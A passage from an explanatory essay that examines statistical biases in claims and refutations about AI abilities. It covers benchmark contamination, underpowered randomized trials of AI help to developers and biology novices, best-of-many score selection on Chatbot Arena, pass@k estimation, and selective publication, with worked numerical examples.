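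This subtraction assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points. As with the ImageNet classifiers, a stronger model may lose less. If the change in difficulty instead lowers both models' log-odds (the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones) by the same amount, the suspect should fall from 70% to about 61%, leaving 6 points instead of 5. The choice of scale matters less here than noise. If each set has 100 questions and the four scores are independent, the standard error of the remaining 5 points is nearly 10 points. For 5 points to equal two standard errors, each set would need about 1,500 questions, or fewer if the two models tend to fail the same questions.

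*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used human contestants to control for differences in difficulty. It compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose older problems are widely available online. If students at a given rank solved 60% of the 2024 problems and 50% of the 2025 problems, an uncontaminated model that solves 50% of the 2025 problems should solve about 60% of the 2024 ones. Many models scored 10 to 20 points above this expectation on the 2024 problems, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points above it. The gap was much smaller on another contest, HMMT, perhaps because HMMT is less well known and less likely to be in training data.

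Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 40 points, but it could explain a gap of 10. Each contest has 30 problems, and each model answered every problem four times. For a model that solves about 60%, the difference between two years has a standard error of 6 to 13 points, depending on how consistently the model solves or fails the same problem. As with GSM1k, the gaps of different models are not independent evidence. Students are also an imperfect control, because a year that is harder for them may not be harder for a model to the same degree.

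Comparing a model's scores on old and new contests can hide contamination if problems similar to the new ones were already online. Balunovic and colleagues found online problems similar to eight from the 2025 AIME, although they judged most of these too easy to affect the results. They concluded that the 2024 scores were inflated and that the reasoning models' ability carried over well to new contests.

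### Exposure in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped to create. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source software projects. In each, a model must fix a reported problem, and hidden tests check the result. The tasks and their solutions are public.

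OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could only have memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. The published examples vary in strength. A good programmer could probably have guessed the fix that GPT-5.2 gave after a hint that a function should not query a database when the username is missing. But Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix when it knew only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them, so a second model checked for leaks. When OpenAI ran the same procedure on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, it found much less contamination and no complete word-for-word fix, which suggests that the procedure does not produce such recall by itself.

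OpenAI also reported serious flaws in at least 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks it audited, often tests that reject correct solutions. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model often failed, which are more likely to be flawed. The 82 tasks are 16% of the full 500. Such flaws lower the scores of models that have not seen the tasks. Exposure can offset this, since a model that remembers the original fix may know requirements that the task description leaves out.

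The audit shows exposure but not how much it raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about 6 points to its score. OpenAI does not say how many of these tasks GPT-5.2 would have solved without exposure, or how much exposure helped on the other tasks. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

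### How much exposure raises a score

Researchers can measure how much contamination raises a benchmark score by deliberately adding benchmark questions to a model's training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven benchmarks, divided them into groups, and put each group into the training text a different number of times. They left out 10,000 questions, then measured the model's accuracy.

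| Model size (parameters) | Not in training data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised the scores of the two larger models by about 15 points. The researchers estimate that a single copy could raise scores by up to 3 points.

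These models had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, an amount known as the Chinchilla rule. Many modern models have ten or more times as much, which dilutes the effect of contamination. When the smallest model had 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies made no detectable difference. Models also forget test questions as training continues. After training on some questions 144 times early on, the smallest model lost the whole advantage once it had trained on about five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text. In a larger model, OLMo-7B, four copies raised scores by 17 points on average, but the gain fell to about 2 points after 13% of the remaining training.

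*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that the gain grows with the number of copies and can fade. It attributes one difference in its results to bias between the groups of questions rather than to contamination. The same bias can arise when developers compare scores on questions they found in their training data with scores on the rest, since widely copied questions may also be easier. Bordt and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 estimated gains of up to 8 and 14 points on two benchmarks.

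Models need new training data to fully forget test examples they have seen. When Bordt and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same text after the exposure, the advantage from that exposure shrank but never disappeared. Contamination is therefore likely to matter more late in development, when developers fine-tune a model on a small dataset. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) fine-tuned ten models on five benchmarks, and scores rose significantly in the vast majority of the 50 combinations.

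Contamination raises a benchmark's total score by roughly the share of questions the model has seen multiplied by its average gain on those questions. If a model has seen 20% of a benchmark and gains 15 points on that part, its total score rises by 3 points. If it saw those questions only early in a long training run, the rise could be close to zero. Overlap between a benchmark and the training data is therefore weak evidence of an inflated score. A model that can still recite the answers during the test, as some did with SWE-bench Verified, has clearly not forgotten them, but the size of its advantage still has to be measured.

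## Small trials, null results and who takes part

Benchmarks measure what a model can do by itself. To find out whether it helps people with their work, researchers run randomized trials, in which chance decides who may use AI or which tasks they may use it for. Some of these trials have found that AI makes no difference or slows people down, and critics can cite them against claims that AI is useful.

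Low power and selective participation can each undermine a trial-based refutation of an AI capability claim. A trial with low power is too small to detect a real benefit, a problem that also limited the basketball experiments. Selective participation occurs when people or tasks leave the trial because of the effect it is meant to measure. If the people who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, the result covers only the remaining people, who gain less.

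### A trial that found developers slower

Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster on set exercises. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this on real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that the developers had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

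Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

The raw averages showed a larger slowdown of 34%, but the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' forecasts. The 19% figure comes from a regression that adjusts for those forecasts. Because the developers made the forecasts before the coin flips, the adjustment reduces noise without adding bias.

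The interval starts at 2%, so it only just excludes zero. Its width implies that the measured slowdown had to be at least about 17% to count as significant. If the true slowdown were 10%, the trial could have detected it only by overestimating it by chance. A method that also allows for random variation in which developers took part gave somewhat wider intervals, and this one could widen only slightly before including zero.

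Becker and colleagues also checked for tasks that developers didn't complete after random assignment. If developers skip hard tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks without AI take less time on average, which makes AI look slower than it is. Developers left 13 tasks unfinished, seven without AI and six with it, and those who left none unfinished were still 21% slower with AI. Developers dropped another 24 tasks on purpose, most often because the tasks proved too hard, and the researchers found no sign that the ban on AI was the reason.

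The researchers warned that AI might still speed up most developers, that later models might help the ones they studied, and that more practice or better tools might make a difference. They suspected that their developers knew the projects too well to need much help. They also noted that people who rely heavily on AI might avoid such a study. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one developer later said they would be unlikely to take part again because they did not want to give up AI on half of their work.

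### Developers who would not give up AI

METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trusted the study's design. In the raw results, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

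More developers declined to take part in METR's later study than in its earlier one because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

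This selection lowers the estimated speedup, because the missing developers expected the most from AI and the missing tasks were those it would probably have helped with most. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true speedup. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

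### Why nobody can subtract the bias

Miller and Sanjurjo could calculate the bias in the hot-hand experiment from each player's number of shots and hit rate. The bias here can't be calculated that way because its size depends on tasks that nobody timed.

Suppose that developers have 100 tasks, each of which takes four hours by hand. AI halves the time on 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it saves 20% of the time overall. If the developers hold back 20 of the tasks on which AI helps, the average time with AI on the other 80 is 3.5 hours, a saving of 12.5%. The trial correctly measures the saving on the submitted tasks, because it still assigns them at random.

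To recover the true figure of 20% from the measured 12.5%, the researchers would need to know how many tasks are missing and how much time AI would have saved on them. If AI saved the same 12.5% on the 20 missing tasks, the true figure would still be 12.5%. If it saved 90%, the true figure would be 28%. The submitted tasks would look the same in both cases. Developers' forecasts cannot show which is right, because they were badly wrong in the first trial.

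When developers abandon tasks after the coin flip, the comparison between work with and without AI becomes unfair, whereas holding tasks back changes which tasks the trial covers. In the second study, some developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. METR thought these problems less severe, but they cast doubt even on the estimate for the tasks that developers did submit.

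TFD (2026), in the blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the published data to explore how large the bias might be. AI reduced task time by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the others, as one would expect if developers can partly tell where AI helps. TFD calculated a reduction of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a large difference, favoured high values throughout, and stressed that no such calculation can truly correct for missing data. The 20% figure is therefore the result of a strong assumption and not an estimate of the true speedup.

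Surveys avoid the problem, since nobody has to give up AI to answer one, but they rely on people's own judgement of AI's effect, which was wrong in the first trial. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier findings in mind.

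A better solution is a design in which participants cannot hold back tasks and do not have to work without AI. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same task, making a program run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two AI models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. But the study compares two models on a single task, so it does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

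### A doubling that most trials would miss

A trial with low statistical power can miss a real effect even when everyone takes part. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a difficult task using only the internet, that AI doubles this to 10%, and that a trial has 76 people in each group. On average, about four people will succeed without AI and eight with it.

Fisher's exact test, a common choice when successes are rare, works like the permutation test for basketball shots. It takes the total number of successes and calculates how often chance alone would put at least as many of them in the AI group. If four people succeed without AI, at least 12 must succeed with it for the p-value to fall below 0.05. When the true success rate with AI is 10%, a group of 76 produces 12 or more successes only about 7% of the time. If only two people succeed without AI, eight successes with it are enough.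 Across all possible combinations of successes in the two groups, the chance of a significant result is about 22%.

Roughly four out of five such trials would therefore find no significant difference, even though AI doubles the success rate. A trial would need about 380 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

### The trial with 153 novices

These numbers are close to those of a real trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work, partly because of fears that they could help people acquire dangerous skills. Over eight weeks, 77 novices had access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 had access only to the internet. The main outcome was the share who completed a core sequence of tasks.

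Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided p-value was .759.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a trial of this size would have had 90% power to detect that gap. At the much lower success rate they saw, they estimated 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. That estimate may be too high, because doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, and their Fisher's exact test would detect that increase only about a quarter of the time.

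The secondary results lean towards a benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant. The closest to significance was 68.8% against 55.3% (p = .059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap on this task grew to 79.7% against 62.5% and became significant (p = .025). That result needs caution because it excludes people based on what they did after the trial began, which can introduce selection bias, although almost the same number were excluded from each group. It is also one of several tests, and the researchers did not adjust for that.

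After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues decided to fit a Bayesian model, which combines the data with initial assumptions to produce a probability for each possible effect. The model pooled all the tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

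On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the results as a positive trend. But the steps of each task follow one another, so someone who gets ahead early adds to several counts, and the 21 results are not independent.

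Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase the number of novices who finished the work, but brought a modest benefit. The evidence for that benefit comes mostly from the later analyses, whose ranges include zero benefit. They also warned against using the result to estimate the worst that the most capable systems could do.

### How to report that nothing happened

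A useful report of a null result starts with the confidence interval. An equivalence test goes further by checking whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Before collecting data, researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, which sets an upper and a lower limit. The tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* uses two one-sided tests, one against each limit. If both reject at the 5% level, researchers can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. This is equivalent to the 90% confidence interval lying entirely between the limits. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recounts that psychologists turned to such tests when they wanted to publish informative failures to replicate findings they suspected were false.

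For the new developers in METR's second study, the 95% interval corresponds to a 90% interval from about 13% less time to 7% more. If savings or losses below 15% do not matter, an equivalence test finds that AI made no important difference on the submitted tasks. If a 10% saving matters, the same data are inconclusive. A critic who decides how large a difference matters after seeing the interval can therefore choose the conclusion.

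The interpretation of the laboratory trial also depends on the choice of scale. A survey of experts and top forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points, or a ratio of 2.25. In percentage points, the trial's 95% interval runs from about −10 to +7, which excludes the predicted gain. As a ratio, the interval reaches 2.62 and includes it, because more than doubling a very low rate adds only a few points. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, who helped to design the trial, argues that the result was informative because it surprised most of the experts and settled how well novices do without AI. This is fair for large gains in percentage points, but someone worried about how many more novices would succeed should care about the ratio, and the trial does not rule out a doubling.

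The table applies the 95% intervals to all of these results.

| Trial | What the interval excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Any time saving for these developers on the tasks they submitted | Savings for other developers, on less familiar projects or with better tools |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | A slowdown of more than 9% on submitted tasks | No effect, or a saving of up to 38%, and more on the tasks they held back |
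| METR, late 2025, new developers | A saving of more than 15% on submitted tasks | No effect, and any saving on the tasks they held back |
| Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 | A rise of more than about 7 points in the share who finish | Twice as many novices finishing, or fewer |

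## Reporting the best or the worst of many results

In METR's later trial, developers biased the result by holding back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Researchers can cause a similar bias by publishing only the most striking of many results. A company overstates its model's ability if it publishes only the best of ten scores, and a critic understates it by publishing only the worst.

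### The expected maximum of N noisy scores

Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 rating points. Any one score is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest of the ten is too low only if all ten are, which happens about one time in 1,000. On average, the highest score is about 15 points too high.

If F(x) is the probability that one score falls below x, the probability that all N independent scores fall below x is F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x), so the best score tends to be higher than a typical one. When the noise follows a bell curve, the best score is too high on average by a number of standard errors that depends only on N, and the worst score is too low by the same amount.

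| Number of results | Average error of the extreme result, in standard errors | Best variant (standard error 10 points) | Worst altered benchmark (standard error 4 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +5.6 | −2.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | +11.6 | −4.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | +15.4 | −6.2 |
| 27 | 2.00 | +20.0 | −8.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | +22.5 | −9.0 |

The last column applies to a critic who alters a benchmark in several ways, with 100 questions in each version. If the model's true accuracy is 80% on every version, the lowest of ten scores will average about 74%. A critic who reports only that score would show a 6-point drop, even though the alterations had no effect. With 1,000 questions per version, the false drop would be about 2 points.

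These figures assume that the errors are independent. Variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, so their scores rise and fall together and luck inflates the best score less. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = .46, the excess for ten variants would be 11 points instead of 15.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points.

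Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. From January to March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. These counts rely on the models' own answers, which are not always accurate.

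They then simulated a company whose variants differ in quality. The best of 20 scored about 50 points higher than a single submission. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, apparently left over from an earlier version. For 50 identical variants, where any gain is pure luck, they calculated a gain of 17.7 points. Their formula, √(2 ln N) standard errors, is an approximation for large N, and the exact multiplier gives about 14 points.

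They also submitted the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. But each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap between identical models is not surprising. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

Arena, as the platform is now called, replied that the spread in the original simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to the site's data. It estimated the selection bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. A technical note from the operators, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

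The operators are right that the best variant's lead is partly real and partly luck. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use in one example, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The top-scoring of 20 variants will score about 39 points above the average variant and will really be about 36 points better, so only 3 or 4 points are bias. If the 20 variants were identical, the bias would be about 12 points. For 50 identical variants, where the whole lead is luck, the two sides' estimates are fairly close: one is 11 points and the other is 14 to 18.

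The real gain may be specific to Arena, however. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge instead of people. Private testing also favors companies that can afford to test many variants, even when the chosen variant's published score is accurate.

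### What changed, and what a lead can survive

In its reply, Arena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the score of any model that a company tested anonymously before release is preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive, with no number specified. Companies may still test several variants, with no fixed limit. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three at a time, and for publication of every score.

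If Arena pools votes cast after the selection with earlier ones, the bias shrinks only gradually. With 3,000 earlier votes and 2,000 later ones, three-fifths of the bias remains, or about 7 of the 11 points. A score based only on the later votes would not have this bias.

A company can also improve its ranking without private tests by openly submitting copies of one model, because each copy is another chance to be lucky. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that this can work under Arena's ranking method in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. When they wrote, the top model won 58% of votes against the model in twentieth place. That is a gap of about 56 points, or three points per place, so 11 points of luck would move a model up about four places.

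Their remedy requires each company to rank its own models. When the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company submits copies A and B and ranks A first. If A scores higher, it keeps its score, and if B scores higher, both get A's score. Either way, the company's best score is the one A would have earned alone, so the extra copy doesn't give the company another chance at a lucky score.

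Many leads on leaderboards are too small to be statistically significant, even before correcting for selection. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. Without any correction for hidden variants, the gap was not significant in 391 pairs.

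For the few larger gaps, they calculated how many hidden variants a maker could have tested before the lead stopped being significant. The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors, which is significant if its maker tested only that model. If the maker had picked it from 27 variants, the lead would be significant only if every pair of variants had scores that correlated at .69 or higher, or .85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. Outsiders cannot check this, because they never see the rejected variants. The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and the calculation is not evidence that anyone selected models this way.

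### Success in at least one of k attempts

Some metrics are designed to score the best of several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a task. It is useful to a programmer who can run tests to find the attempt that works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = .10 and ten attempts, it is .65.

Researchers have to estimate p, and putting their estimate into this formula gives too low an answer on average. If they sample ten attempts on this task, the average estimate of pass@10 is .49. All ten attempts fail about 35% of the time, which makes the estimate zero, and lucky samples cannot make up for this because the estimate can never exceed 1. This finite-sample bias shrinks with more attempts, and with 100 the average estimate rises to .63. The bias makes models look worse than they are, so it favours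 a refutation.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues gave an unbiased formula. If c of n attempts succeed, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

The unbiased estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With one success in five attempts, four of the ten possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is .40, compared with .36 from the biased method. The unbiased estimate requires at least k attempts. With exactly k attempts, the estimate for a single task is always 0 or 1, which is right on average but very noisy.

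Averaging p over tasks before applying the simple formula causes the opposite error. Suppose a model fails half of the tasks on every attempt and solves each of the others on 20% of attempts. Its average p is .10, so the formula gives a pass@10 of .65. But its true pass@10 is 0 on the first half and .89 on the second, or .45 overall.

Predicting pass@k for a k much larger than the number of samples is harder, because it depends on very rare successes. A model that solves a task once in 200 attempts on average has a 61% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, but a 99% chance of at least one success in 1,000. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compares prediction methods on problems with 10,000 recorded attempts each. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale often gave impossible probabilities above 1, while an earlier method that fitted a distribution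 of success rates consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. The paper's own method, which fits a beta distribution to the success rates and adaptively chooses which problems to sample, came closest to the true values.

### Which studies get published

Selection can also happen between research teams. Suppose an AI tool's true effect is a gain of 4 points, and ten teams each measure it with a standard error of 4 points. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about +10 and the lowest about −2. If the first published paper reports the highest and the reply reports the lowest, readers will see a large benefit followed by a refutation. The average of all ten estimates would probably be close to the true value.

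Ioannidis and Trikalinos observed such swings in medical research in 2005 and called them the Proteus phenomenon, after a Greek god who kept changing shape. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes them as rapid alternations between exaggerated claims and extreme contradictions.

Pfeiffer, Bertram and Ioannidis (2011), in *Quantifying Selective Reporting and the Proteus Phenomenon for Multiple Datasets*, measured selective reporting in 1,167 results on 102 genetic markers for Alzheimer's disease. They modelled how the results would be distributed without selection and estimated which ones were missing. Selection was stronger among first studies of a marker, where nonsignificant results were only 44% as likely to be published as significant ones, than among replications, where they were 84% as likely.

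Among replications from the next two years, a nonsignificant result that agreed with the direction of the first study was 73% as likely to appear as one that opposed it (interval 55% to 96%). The interval only just excludes 100%, which would mean equal treatment, so this is modest evidence of a further bias toward results that contradict the first study.

Not everyone sees these swings as harmful. *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* simulates researchers who test each new result against the pooled estimate from earlier publications. It treats contradiction as part of how science corrects itself.

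Refutations of AI claims could be subject to the same selection, since a critic who finds no problem with a benchmark has less to publish. The effects reported in some prominent refutations shrank on closer analysis, including the accuracy drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test and the largest gaps on GSM1k. But neither correction shows that anyone had withheld other results, and disputes like these attract attention partly because a later analysis found something wrong. Estimating how often selection occurs would require a large collection like the one for Alzheimer's markers, covering AI claims and their replications, including those that caused no dispute.

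### Successes without a denominator

A list of successes gives little information about the success rate unless the number of attempts is also known. This problem has become prominent in mathematics, where AI systems have solved many questions posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped move about 100 of these questions to the "solved" column of a website that tracks them, mostly by finding solutions already in the literature.

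The mathematician Terence Tao considers the failure to report negative results one of the biggest biases in judging how often AI tools succeed. People who try a tool on an open problem and fail have little reason to say so, and fewer people share reported failures than successes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts, including failures, in which the success rate was one to two percent.

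The problems also differ enormously in difficulty. The Decoder reports Tao's warning that many of the easier ones had received little serious study, so a problem open for 50 years may not have had 50 years of work put into it. The success rate therefore depends heavily on which problems people choose.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoided both difficulties by fixing the list of problems in advance. Bloom, who runs the website, picked 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty, all still open in August 2026. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to write a proof or disproof that the proof checker Lean would accept. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

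GPT-6 Astra then got more attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, including a question that Erdős posed in 1931. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but two others in only one of three attempts each. All attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or over $44,000 per solved conjecture. As with pass@k, the number solved at least once grows with the number of attempts, so readers need to know how many attempts were made to interpret it.

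When a company publishes the best of many noisy scores, part of that score is luck. But a proof that passes the checker is correct however many attempts failed before it. The five solutions therefore show that GPT-6 Astra can solve hard open problems, though counting the missing failures would lower its success rate.

Lists of AI failures also lack a denominator, the total number of questions asked. If a model answers 99% of questions correctly and a million people ask it one question each, it will give about 10,000 wrong answers. A sceptic could fill a long article with them, and the article would look much the same if the model were right only half the time.

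## How to test a refutation before relying on it

The flaw in the basketball study went unnoticed for three decades, until Miller and Sanjurjo calculated what results the original method would give for players with no hot hand. The checks below apply the same idea to refutations of claims about AI capabilities.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Which way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the exact estimator and the unit it averages over | With no real effect, the estimator does not average the value the critic assumed | Either way, depending on the direction of the bias |
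| List every point where an outcome decided whether data counted | The model's answers influenced which questions, runs or test sets stayed in | Against the claim if successes dropped out more often, for it if failures did |
| Simulate a model whose ability is real and constant | The method shows a loss of ability anyway | Against the claim |
| Plant an effect of known size in simulated data | The method usually misses it | Towards the side that benefits from finding nothing |
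| Compare the interval with the smallest effect that matters | The interval includes both no effect and effects that matter | Towards the side that treats the question as settled |
| Measure again on data that played no part in the selection | The effect shrinks | Towards whoever selected the first data |
| State what remains | The conclusion is much broader than the remaining effect | Towards whoever drew the conclusion |

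### A worked example

Suppose a critic gives a model 100 five-step problems and 100 thirty-step problems. The model solves 90% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones, and the critic concludes that it does not really reason.

The estimator here is the share of short answers that are entirely right minus the share of long answers that are. Because each answer is scored as a whole, a model that is equally reliable per step at every length will show a drop, as with the Tower of Hanoi. The critic assumed that it would show none.

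The critic's notes show that outcomes affected the data in two ways, both of which lower the score on long problems. The critic wrote four sets of 100 long problems and reported only the set with the lowest score. The critic also counted six answers in each set as wrong because they hit the output limit.

The next check is to simulate a model that gets each step right with the same probability at any problem length. To solve 90% of the five-step problems, it needs a probability of about 97.9% per step. A 30-step problem is six times as long, so the model solves .9⁶, or 53%, of those. If the output limit cuts off 6% of answers, regardless of whether they were correct so far, the score falls to 50%. The standard error for 100 problems is 5 points, and the lowest score from four sets is on average about one standard error too low, which brings the score down to 45%. The critic's method would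 therefore show an average drop of 45 points for a model whose per-step reliability never changes. The reported drop was 50 points, so only about 5 points need another explanation.

Before dismissing those 5 points, one should check whether the corrected comparison could detect a real loss of reliability. If long problems lowered the model's score by 10 points more than a constant error rate predicts, the comparison would find a significant difference only about 15% of the time. This is mainly because the short score is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 84% to 96%. With a constant error rate, the ends of that interval predict long scores of 35% and 78%, even before accounting for the cut-offs and the choice of the lowest set.

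Suppose everyone agreed beforehand that an extra loss of 10 points would matter. The estimate is 5 points, with an interval from about −16 to +26. The data are compatible with no extra loss and with a loss more than twice the agreed threshold, so they support neither the critic nor the model's defenders.

A new measurement can narrow the interval. An error in the short score becomes about 3.5 times as large in the prediction for long problems, so most of the new problems should be short. Suppose the critic writes 4,000 short problems and 1,000 long ones, excludes none, and raises the output limit until no answer reaches it. The model again solves 90% of the short problems, and it solves 49% of the long ones. A constant error rate would give 53% on the long problems, so the extra loss is 4 points, with an interval from just below 0 to about 9.

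The remaining drop is 41 points, and a constant error rate per step accounts for 37 of them, so the drop is not good evidence that the model's reasoning breaks down with length. The model still fails half of the 30-step problems, which matters to anyone who needs them solved. The correction also doesn't prove that the model reasons, since a model that had imperfectly memorized a procedure could make errors at the same constant rate.

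### What a human baseline adds

In the worked example, a formula gives the score to expect from a model with constant ability. When a score depends on people's judgement, no formula gives the rate at which they would reject good work, so researchers have to measure it by giving the same judges work of known quality.

METR (2026) studied whether maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, would merge model-written patches (proposed code changes) that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted 95 tasks from three projects, and 265 of their 475 patches passed. The maintainers, who did not know where the patches came from, accepted about 37% of those 265. They rejected between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, according to LeadDev, a publication for software engineers.

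Maintainers accepted only 37% of the AI patches that passed the tests. But METR also gave them about half of the original human-written patches, all of which the real projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of those. Relative to that baseline, the AI patches did 55% as well. Across all 95 tasks, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 points higher than the share that maintainers accepted. After METR divided the acceptance rates by the human baseline, the gap fell to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The raw figure exaggerated the gap, but test scores still overstate how much AI code maintainers would merge.

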